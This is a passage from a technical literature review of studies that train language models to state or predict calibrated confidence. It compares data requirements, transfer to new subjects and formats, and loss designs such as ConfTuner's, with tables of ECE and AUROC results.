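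Multiply-divide is better evidence against the surface explanation because the surface features did worse there than the constant. One LessWrong reader had expected the opposite, that the fine-tuned model would do best on Multiply-divide because it could judge difficulty from the number of digits. Lin and colleagues argue that such rules fail because some questions with small numbers, such as 6 + 5 + 7, are hard for GPT-3. However, they tested only one set of features, and in slides from a talk they qualified the claim with "Not for heuristics we tested".

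The researchers favor the explanation that GPT-3 already represented something about whether its answers were correct and learned to put it into words. Part of the evidence is that the linear probe scored slightly better than the best possible constant on Multiply-divide (14.0 against 14.6), so the embedding contained some information that carried over. The paper describes the probe as worse than the fine-tuned model, but on Multiply-divide this is true only of the model that used the five words. On both measures, the probe did better than the model that stated numbers. The embeddings also came from a different GPT-3 model, which OpenAI had trained to judge similarity of meaning, though the researchers expected the original model's embeddings to give similar results.

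Later work that examined a model's internal activity directly makes this explanation more plausible. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the activity of the small model Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of three-digit additions, just before the model wrote its answer. Most of the classifiers predicted whether the answer's first digit would be right with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was still over 80% on addition steps inside word problems, which they hadn't been trained on. Classifiers could often recover the correct first digit even when the model wrote a wrong one. The model's activity therefore contains information about whether its answer will be right, and classifiers can still read it in a new context, at least within addition. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a model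 can learn to state this information.

The other evidence is that GPT-3 needed very few examples. Instead of fine-tuning the model, Lin and colleagues put between 1 and 50 labelled Add-subtract examples in the prompt. They drew a new random set for every test question, because with a fixed set GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence of the last example. They computed confidence as a weighted average of the five most likely tokens, a method that slightly lowered the fine-tuned model's calibration error on Multi-answer, from 16.4 to 14.6. At the low end of the range of examples, GPT-3 was badly calibrated on both test sets. It began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 its calibration curves were close to those of the fine-tuned model.

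Fifty examples can cover fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks, and none of the test questions. The researchers argue that GPT-3 could hardly have learned new features of difficulty from so few examples and must have used ones it already had. That seems right, but those features need not be a sense of its own uncertainty. GPT-3 could already recognize long numbers, and fifty examples are enough to show that long numbers go with low labels. The talk slides give "Maybe" as the answer to whether the model uses features it had before training.

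### How far the questions moved

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the content and format of their questions "did not shift much". Every test was short arithmetic with an answer that a program could check, and the tests differed mainly in how often GPT-3 was right. They proposed tests on history and biology, on chat and long answers, and on forecasting, and other researchers have since run several of these. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the original team guessed that training on simple mathematics would not help a model forecast real events.

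Nobody appears to have repeated the CalibratedMath experiment on a newer model. The suite is a useful test only for models of roughly GPT-3's ability. Smaller models of the time got so many questions wrong that always stating 0% would have been reasonably well calibrated, and today's leading models would get so many right that the same would be true of always stating 100%. A modern version would need harder questions, with the same spread of accuracies across sub-tasks.

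The nearest successors give each question its own label instead of using one label per sub-task. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on school mathematics problems, with labels based on agreement among repeated answers. Calibration improved on competition mathematics and on multiple-choice science questions, a larger change of content than any in CalibratedMath. But the models also became better at solving problems, so the calibration gain cannot be attributed to better confidence alone.

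*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such results. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B with labels based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. They had registered their procedure and success criteria in advance, but the trained model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones on held-out questions. The same method worked well when they removed a filter from the training set. They report this second result as exploratory because they made the change after seeing the first.

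## Small sets of graded answers: how much data broad transfer needs

A program can grade any number of arithmetic answers, but on most subjects someone has to supply a correct answer or check the model's. The amount of grading work therefore depends on how many graded examples confidence fine-tuning needs. Several studies put the number between one thousand and a few thousand. Most of that evidence comes from classifiers trained to predict correctness, not from models trained to state their confidence, and the number is hard to interpret unless we know how varied the examples were.

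### Training on trivia alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The prediction came from an output added to the model, separate from its text.

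The researchers also tried a version in which the model wrote its confidence, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped examples in the prompt would help this version on new tasks, but dropped it after early experiments showed no major gains.

One classifier was trained only on TriviaQA, which has a large training set, and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, short Python functions and LAMBADA, where the model guesses the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

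| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

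The trivia classifier ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, perhaps because hard sums are easy to recognise. Its probabilities did not transfer, however, and its Brier score was worse on arithmetic than on trivia. On LAMBADA, both its ranking and its probabilities were poor. It gave uniformly low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get.

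Training on four tasks helped on all of them and also on school mathematics, which neither classifier had seen. There, the AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration improved too, although the classifier went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones.

The classifier had learned more than which trivia topics are hard, because its estimates also responded sensibly to information that never appeared in its training. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%. On school mathematics, partial solutions also raised the estimate, but those that led to a wrong answer raised it less.

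### A thousand examples from 16 datasets

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used a much more varied training set of about 20,000 graded answers. The questions came from 16 public datasets on school science, common sense, reading comprehension, mathematics and other subjects. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and tested mainly on MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the answer options.

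They compared three designs:

- A probe, which is a small neural network, reads the model's last layer after the question and answer. The model itself does not change.
- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) add small trainable matrices to the model's layers, so that training can also change what the probe reads.
- The third design keeps the adapters but replaces the probe with a prompt. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and the probability of "ii" is the confidence.

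The frozen probe was good enough to beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. Good results on open-ended questions required adapters and the prompt.

The researchers then varied the training set from 200 to 20,000 examples and tested on open-ended MMLU. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat two untrained methods: reading off the probability when the model is asked whether its answer is true, and measuring agreement among ten sampled answers. More examples helped further, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

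Beating these methods is a modest achievement. Agreement between samples could be well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly. Stated confidence without training ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained designs, but it was badly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

The figure of 1,000 also leaves out the 2,000 further graded answers that Kapoor and colleagues set aside to choose a temperature. If they did this for the smaller training sets too, the total was about 3,000. The 2,000 answers came from the same mixture as the training data, so the temperature also had to transfer to MMLU. If the 1,000 training examples were drawn evenly from 16 datasets, the model saw many kinds of question but only about 60 examples from each dataset.

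During training, the researchers added a penalty based on how much the model's predictions for the answer tokens differed from the original model's. Averaged over the six models, this cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised the AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. The number of examples therefore does not guarantee calibrated probabilities by itself.

Calibration on the open-ended questions also depends on the grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On five MMLU subjects, its estimate of the model's accuracy differed from the human graders' estimate by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by almost 15 points in anatomy and mathematics. A classifier can therefore agree perfectly with this grader and still be miscalibrated when humans grade the answers.

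### New subjects, formats and tasks

The 16 training datasets contained almost no social science, yet Kapoor and colleagues found that the third design did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. This is encouraging, although MMLU consists of exam questions, as do several of the training datasets.

To test transfer between formats, they trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, and the reverse. Moving from multiple choice to open-ended was harder, perhaps because a multiple-choice model only has to judge a few given options, whereas open-ended answers can be wrong in many more ways. The frozen probe did not transfer well in this direction. The design with adapters and a prompt did almost as well as when the formats matched, and better than a frozen probe trained on open-ended questions.

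On questions with no known answer, the trained models also gave lower confidence than untrained methods did, and they remained calibrated on answerable questions from the same collection. This did not require any unanswerable training examples.

Programming differed most from the training data, which contained no code. The test was 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The table compares the trained classifier with asking the untrained model whether its answer is true.

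| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one and got slightly worse for the others. If the trained classifier was overconfident throughout, it gave Llama's programs an average chance of about 50% of working, when only 3% did, and Mistral 7B Instruct's programs an average chance of 77%, when only 21% did. Overconfidence like this follows from Bayes' rule when accuracy falls, and a temperature chosen on easier questions could not correct it. The sample is small, so Llama's AUROC of 0.80 depends on where two correct programs fell in the ranking.

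### What the classifiers had learned

These classifiers might judge the answers, or they might take the shortcut of recognising kinds of question that the model often gets wrong.

To separate the two, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels, which recorded whether the model had answered correctly. Because every answer in the data was now wrong, only the question could help predict the label. A classifier trained on this data did about as well as the frozen probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than a classifier of the same design trained on the real answers.

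So part of the full method's performance on MMLU comes from recognising question types. Only the rest is likely to transfer to very different subjects, given that the question-only predictor tested by Seo and colleagues did poorly in new domains.

A model can predict whether another model's answers are right. Mistral 7B did this for Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B itself did. Classifiers trained on general-purpose text embeddings, which were computed without access to the answering model, did about as well as the frozen probe.

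Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-prediction. One of their models gave itself an average 0.46 probability of answering correctly on questions that only it got right, and 0.41 on questions that only a second model got right. The two results are compatible if models have a little private information that most tests hide, as Ashuach and colleagues argue. In their experiments, the advantage on factual questions grew in the model's later layers, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from memory retrieval.

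A model can also learn to state its confidence in another model's answers. *ConfTuner* trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this for GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Over five datasets, Llama's confidences had an average ECE of 0.097 and an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own. A small set of graded answers can therefore help even when users cannot train the model that answers, although a second model that shares its misconceptions will miss the resulting errors.

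### Later studies with few labels

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* appears to confirm the figure of 1,000, but its method also uses another large source of data. In the first stage, the model learns to predict how often 20 sampled answers to a question agree with its main answer. This stage requires no known answers and used more than 560,000 questions. In the second stage, the model learns from 1,000 questions with known answers. As in the work of Kadavath and colleagues, an added output gives the confidence before the model answers.

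The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B. The training questions came only from the familiar datasets, but both the familiar and new datasets contain free-form factual questions, mostly based on Wikipedia.

| Method | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | ECE, familiar | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 answers, no training | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Trained on agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
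| Trained on 1,000 graded questions only | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Trained on agreement, then 1,000 graded questions | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Training on grades alone, with all 560,000 questions graded, reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the familiar datasets. The two-stage method reportedly achieves about 98% of this. But guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the two-stage method achieves 95% of the gain over guessing for Qwen2.5 7B and 89% for Llama 3 8B.

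Training on 1,000 graded questions alone was no better at ranking answers on the familiar datasets than agreement without any training. This result is much less favourable than Kapoor and colleagues', although differences in the models, questions and baselines may explain it. Each question here also counts as one label but supplies the fraction of 20 sampled answers that were right, so by Kapoor and colleagues' count it is closer to 20 graded answers. These are marked automatically once someone has provided the correct answer.

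The researchers describe the second stage as aligning confidence with accuracy, but it also taught the model to rank answers. On questions that require combining two facts, AUROC rose from 0.54 after the first stage to 0.82 after the second. The sampled answers to these questions often agreed with each other when they were wrong, and the graded questions evidently taught the model to recognise such cases.

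Large numbers of labels did not make up for a lack of variety. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format was absent from training, the model trained only on grades still did worse than the two-stage model, even with more than 560,000 graded questions. It fell short even though Kapoor and colleagues found that moving from open-ended to multiple-choice questions is easier than the reverse.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even smaller number. Its classifiers, which predict success before the model solves a problem, improved up to about 300 or 400 labelled examples and then levelled off. But they learned from another classifier that had seen the solutions and trained on the full training set, so the count covers only the last step of the training. The test questions also came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the result doesn't measure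 transfer to new subjects.

### Whether the figure holds for stated confidence

All of these studies except *ConfTuner* trained correctness classifiers, whose probabilities do not appear in the reply. Kapoor and colleagues need two versions of the model, one to answer and one, with the adapters switched on, to judge the answer, and they leave a single model that does both to future work. Their results show that a thousand varied examples can teach a model to separate right answers from wrong ones, but not that the model will then write suitable confidence numbers in its replies.

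The best evidence on how much data broad transfer needs comes from *ConfTuner*, which trained models to write their confidence after the answer. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 500 to 10,000 graded answers from one dataset, HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts from Wikipedia. Average results over five datasets, four of which were not used in training, were good with 2,000 examples and improved little after that. Two earlier methods for training stated confidence used more data: LACIE used 100,000 sampled answers and SaySelf used 9 million. *ConfTuner* doesn't use substitute labels for confidence and needs only one answer per question.

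Whether 2,000 examples are enough depends on the model. On the four new datasets, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.66. Qwen2.5 7B had a similar gain in AUROC, from 0.60 to 0.68, but its ECE fell only from 0.31 to 0.25. Qwen had learned to rank answers better, but the probabilities it stated were still poorly calibrated. Transfer was not the main problem, since its ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on.

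Training a model to state its confidence does not seem to require more data than training a classifier to predict it. *ConfTuner* compared its Llama model with a linear classifier on top of the unchanged Llama. Across the five datasets, the average ECE was 0.108 for the stated confidence and 0.200 for the classifier. Initializing the classifier with the model's own output weights instead of random ones reduced its ECE to 0.131, so some of the poor performance of probes on frozen models may come from their initialization rather than from information missing in the model.

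Putting a few examples in the prompt needs less data but is unreliable. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three examples from the same dataset slightly improved the Brier score of stated confidence for all three models on school mathematics and slightly worsened it for all three on trivia. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, ten examples cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B on the familiar datasets from 0.37 to 0.22 but lowered the AUROC of Llama 3 8B from 0.62 to 0.57.

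Xiao and colleagues instead searched a large collection of graded answers for the five most similar to each new one. This raised Qwen3 32B's AUROC on answers by Llama 3.1 8B from 0.83 to 0.86, but did not help a smaller model. The method avoids training but still requires thousands of graded answers.

None of these studies varies the number of examples and the number of datasets separately for stated confidence. *ConfTuner* varied only the number of examples, all from one dataset, and Kapoor and colleagues used the same mixture of 16 datasets throughout. A direct test would train one model to state its confidence using, say, 2,000 answers from one dataset and another using 2,000 answers from 16 datasets, then compare them on subjects that neither had seen.

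## Supervised training of stated confidence, tested on new subjects and new ways of reporting

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) come closest to testing whether training on a variety of subjects helps. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, the latest version of their study, they trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence on questions from either one subject or three, then tested the models on other subjects. They also tested whether learning to give a numerical confidence for a single answer makes a model better at choosing which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

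### From three subjects to three others

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (exam questions, mostly with ten options), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. The models had to answer with only a letter, integer or short phrase, which is presumably why GPT-4.1-mini got only 46% of the GSM8K questions right.

Converting agreement among ten sampled answers into a confidence label can change the figure greatly. On MMLU-Pro, an answer that came up eight times in ten might be right only 35% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the conversion and trained GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement, its AUROC on the training subjects hardly changed, but its ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. The model thus learned to rank its answers from agreement and learned the right level of confidence from the conversion. Since the researchers fitted the conversion to each training dataset,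 there is less reason to expect the level than the ranking to hold on other subjects.

The random noise in the labels made no measurable difference to calibration or discrimination, but it did increase the number of distinct confidence values GPT-4.1-mini used on trivia, from 12 without noise to 81 with it.

Training on all three subjects together greatly improved calibration on new questions from those subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.04 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.75 to 0.06 on GSM8K and from 0.42 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. Its AUROCs rose to 0.67, 0.77 and 0.86, close to or above those of ten-sample agreement (0.71, 0.80 and 0.79), though the trained model needs only one reply. Training on the subjects together worked almost as well as training on each separately.

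The new subjects were popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA, here with two options per question), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench):

| Model | Test | Accuracy before | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Misconceptions | 81% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| | Medicine | 69% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| | Law | 58% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
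| Llama 3.1 70B | Misconceptions | 80% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| | Medicine | 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| | Law | 56% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

Every AUROC rose, though some only slightly. GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC rose by 0.05 on the new subjects, compared with 0.17 on the training subjects, and its average ECE fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.57. Knowing the stated confidence also removed a larger share of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct. On the new subjects, this share rose from 1–10% to 7–19%.

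The untrained models' stated confidence explains the worse calibration on misconceptions. Both models evidently stated about 90% whatever the subject, and they looked well calibrated on misconceptions because they happened to get about 80% of those questions right. If an untrained model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Across all six test sets, that sum is between 90% and 96% for GPT-4.1-mini and between 88% and 95% for Llama.

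Training then gave the model's stated confidence a much lower starting point. To get a better spread of agreement levels, Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, most of them easy. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the remaining questions was 31% on MMLU-Pro, 23% on GSM8K and 56% on TriviaQA, so its labels averaged about 32% over the combined training set. Such a large shift in accuracy between the training questions and the new subjects should make the model underconfident on the new subjects. If it was underconfident at every confidence level on misconceptions, it stated about 60% on average and was right 78% of the time. The higher AUROC is consistent with this.

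The same reasoning may explain why Llama was better calibrated than GPT-4.1-mini in medicine and law. Llama's labels averaged a little under one half, much closer to the 62% and 52% of questions it answered correctly in those subjects after training. The models had still learned more than to repeat an average confidence. If GPT-4.1-mini had always stated 32% confidence, it would have been 46 points too low on misconceptions, 36 in medicine and 30 in law, so an ECE of 0.18 to 0.20 is a clear improvement.

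### Training on one subject

Steyvers and colleagues also trained each model on one subject and tested it on the other two:

| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
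| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.60 |

The ECE fell in all twelve cases, often by a lot, but the AUROC rose by only 0.04 or 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.15 on the subject used in training. Much of the calibration gain may therefore come from stating lower confidence everywhere, which helps on any set where the model is usually wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, always stating the average training label would have given an average ECE of 0.24 over the six tests, compared with 0.16 for the trained model. For Llama, the constant would have given 0.26 and the trained model had 0.27, so by this measure training on one subject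 did no better than always stating the average.

Training on trivia, the subject with the highest accuracy, transferred worst to other subjects. After this training, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy in mathematics also fell from 21% to 6%, while Llama's fell only from 30% to 27%. These drops are exceptions. Training generally left accuracy unchanged, as one would expect when the labels use the model's own most common answer.

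Steyvers and colleagues conclude that transfer works better when the training set covers several subjects. That is plausible, but the number of subjects wasn't the only difference. The combined set had about 4,800 examples if it pooled all three single-subject sets, which had 800 or 2,000 each. The published scores also come from different tests. Models trained on the combined set were tested on misconceptions, medicine and law, while models trained on one subject were tested on the other training subjects.

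### Choosing between two questions

A model that can estimate its chance of answering a question correctly should be able to pick which of two questions it is more likely to get right. In the comparison task, the model reads two questions, names the one it is more confident about, and then answers both. Steyvers and colleagues trained for this task with 2,000 pairs of questions per subject. The correct choice in each pair was the question on which the model's sampled answers agreed more.

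They scored the choices in two ways. One score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the question with more agreement. The other uses only pairs in which the model gets one question right and one wrong, and is the share in which it picks the one it gets right. Both work like an AUROC, with 0.5 for guessing. These are averages over misconceptions, medicine and law:

| Model | Training | One answer: ECE | One answer: AUROC | Two questions: picks more agreement | Two questions: picks the right one |
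|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| | Single answers | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| | Comparisons | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Both | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | Single answers | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| | Comparisons | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | Both | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

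Each kind of training transferred to new subjects but not to the other task. The one apparent exception is GPT-4.1-mini, which rose from 0.61 to 0.64 in picking the right question after training on single answers, but the researchers' pooled estimate of that change is zero. Training on comparisons did not improve the ECE, which is unsurprising because comparisons contain no numbers. It did not improve the AUROC either, even though AUROC measures ranking and a comparison is a ranking.

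Training on both tasks gave the best stated confidence for both models. It also gave the best comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama compared questions slightly better when trained on comparisons alone. Training on both tasks used roughly twice as many examples, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

Steyvers and colleagues infer that the models learned two separate routines that don't draw on a common signal of uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the tasks ask for confidence at different times. The model gives a number after its answer in the single-answer task, but in the comparison task it chooses between two questions before answering either. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gathers much of the relevant information while it processes its answer, so a model that has learned to use this information would not have it when comparing two unanswered questions.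 Asking the model to choose after it has answered both questions would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A loss for the confidence number

*ConfTuner* asks the same question about transfer with a different training method. The model answers a question, a grader marks the answer right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$), and the loss acts only at the point where the model is about to write its confidence:

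1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The method keeps the scores for the numbers 0 to 100 and converts them into probabilities $q_0, \dots, q_{100}$ that sum to 1.
2. Given the outcome, each number has its own Brier score. The loss is the average of these scores, weighted by the model's probability of writing each number:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

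3. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss.

Suppose the model is 80% likely to write "90" and 20% likely to write "50". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70. If it is right, the loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.06. Minimising this loss therefore shifts probability towards low numbers when answers are wrong and towards high numbers when they are right.

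For a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-p) + \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - p\right)^2.$$

This is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to $p$, so a model with a two-thirds chance of being right does best by always writing 67. Writing 66 instead is penalised only very slightly, whereas ordinary supervised training on a label of 67 would penalise 66 as heavily as 5.

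The main experiments trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, and an extra one trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K instead. The results for Llama show how much the training subject matters:

| Test | ECE: untrained | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: GSM8K | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
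| GSM8K | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| StrategyQA | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

(StrategyQA has questions that require unstated intermediate steps.)

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive. After training on HotpotQA, where it got 33% of the questions right, Llama got 72% right on TriviaQA and had an ECE of 0.04 on both. If it had learned only to state its average HotpotQA accuracy, its confidence on TriviaQA would have been 39 points too low. Its stated confidence must have risen because the trivia questions were easier for it, so a shift in accuracy does not always make average confidence too high or too low.

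On TruthfulQA there was hardly any shift (Llama got 37% right), yet the ECE was 0.20 and the AUROC only 0.57, as one would expect if misconceptions produce the same internal signals as knowledge. *ConfTuner* reports that calibration improved on this dataset, while Steyvers and colleagues report that it worsened, but the trained models had similar ECEs, between 0.18 and 0.20 for GPT-4.1-mini and the two Llama models. The starting points differed because the questions in *ConfTuner* were apparently open-ended, and the untrained models got far fewer of them right.

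Results varied between models. Ministral 8B's average ECE over the four new datasets fell from 0.38 to 0.21 and its average AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.65, but its AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at 0.51, close to chance. Accuracy mostly changed little, although on StrategyQA it fell by 4 percentage points for Llama and 6 for Ministral.

### Words and hedges in place of percentages

*ConfTuner* also changed how the models reported their confidence, in one test by having them choose between "high", "medium" and "low". Averaged over all five datasets, including HotpotQA, the AUROC rose after training from 0.57 to 0.65 for Llama, from 0.55 to 0.63 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.52 to 0.66 for Ministral. These scores are a little lower than those for percentages, partly because three levels produce many ties. The prompt defined each level as a range of percentages, with "high" as 66% to 100%, so a model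 could have worked out a percentage and converted it to a level.

Another test prompted Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words while answering, which produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o then converted each reply to a percentage.

| Llama 3.1 8B, average over five datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, untrained | 0.28 | 0.59 |
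| Percentages, trained | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Free wording, untrained | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Free wording, trained | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Training on percentages therefore improved the model's hedging too, although the training included no hedged replies. The gain in ECE was modest, and on StrategyQA the trained model's hedges were worse calibrated than the untrained model's (0.17 against 0.11). The untrained hedges were already a better guide than the untrained percentages, so training had less room to improve them. GPT-4o's part in the scoring is also a weakness, because if it saw the answers along with the hedges, its own knowledge of the subject may have influenced the percentages it assigned.

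The researchers also asked for the confidence before the answer, reversing the order used in training. The average AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.64 and the ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but both were still better than the untrained model's in the same order (0.59 and 0.34). Some of the benefit of training therefore remains when the model hasn't yet given its answer, which is evidence that timing doesn't fully explain the failed comparisons. Choosing between two questions may be further from the training task than these changes, which all still ask about one answer at a time.

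*ConfTuner* offers less evidence about transfer between numerical scales. It trained Llama separately on a 0–9 scale and on percentages, and found similar results on HotpotQA (ECEs of 0.06 and 0.04, AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.74). This shows that the method works with either scale, but testing transfer would require training on one scale and testing on the other.

### Whether reasoning and retrieval need separate training

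*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) argues that no single kind of confidence training works for all tasks. It divides tasks into two families, one centred on reasoning and the other on retrieving or copying information. Supervised confidence training transferred within each family, but across families it worsened both calibration and accuracy. In particular, training on retrieval did not carry over to reasoning.

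The proposed reason is that low confidence means different things in the two families. In a mathematics problem it reflects doubt about whether each step is correct, while in a retrieval task it reflects doubt about whether the model has found the right piece of evidence. When the researchers split confidence into these two parts, supervised training alone restored transfer between the families.

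Other work supports the claim about transfer within reasoning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, two small models trained on GSM8K became better calibrated on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge):

| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 41% → 57% | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 65% → 69% | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.73 |
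| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH-500 | 55% → 56% | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 52% → 57% | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

Higher accuracy explains part of the improvement in calibration. If an overconfident model's stated confidence stayed the same, each extra percentage point of accuracy would lower its ECE by about 0.01. On that basis, the accuracy gains account for roughly half of Llama's improvement on MATH-500 and most of Qwen's on ARC-Challenge, but only a small part of the other two improvements.

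The trained Llama model also wrote longer solutions when its confidence was low, and it checked its own work in 20% of its replies to GSM8K questions, up from under 1.5%. *Confidence is Not Universal* reports the same two behaviours in its reasoning family. A control experiment with random confidence labels gave shorter solutions and slightly lower accuracy than the correct labels did. But the ECE on GSM8K was still about 0.11 with random labels, half the untrained model's 0.21. Labels with no information about individual questions can thus produce much of an apparent calibration gain, so the AUROCs are better evidence of transfer here. (In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, supervised training serves as a first stage before reinforcement learning.)

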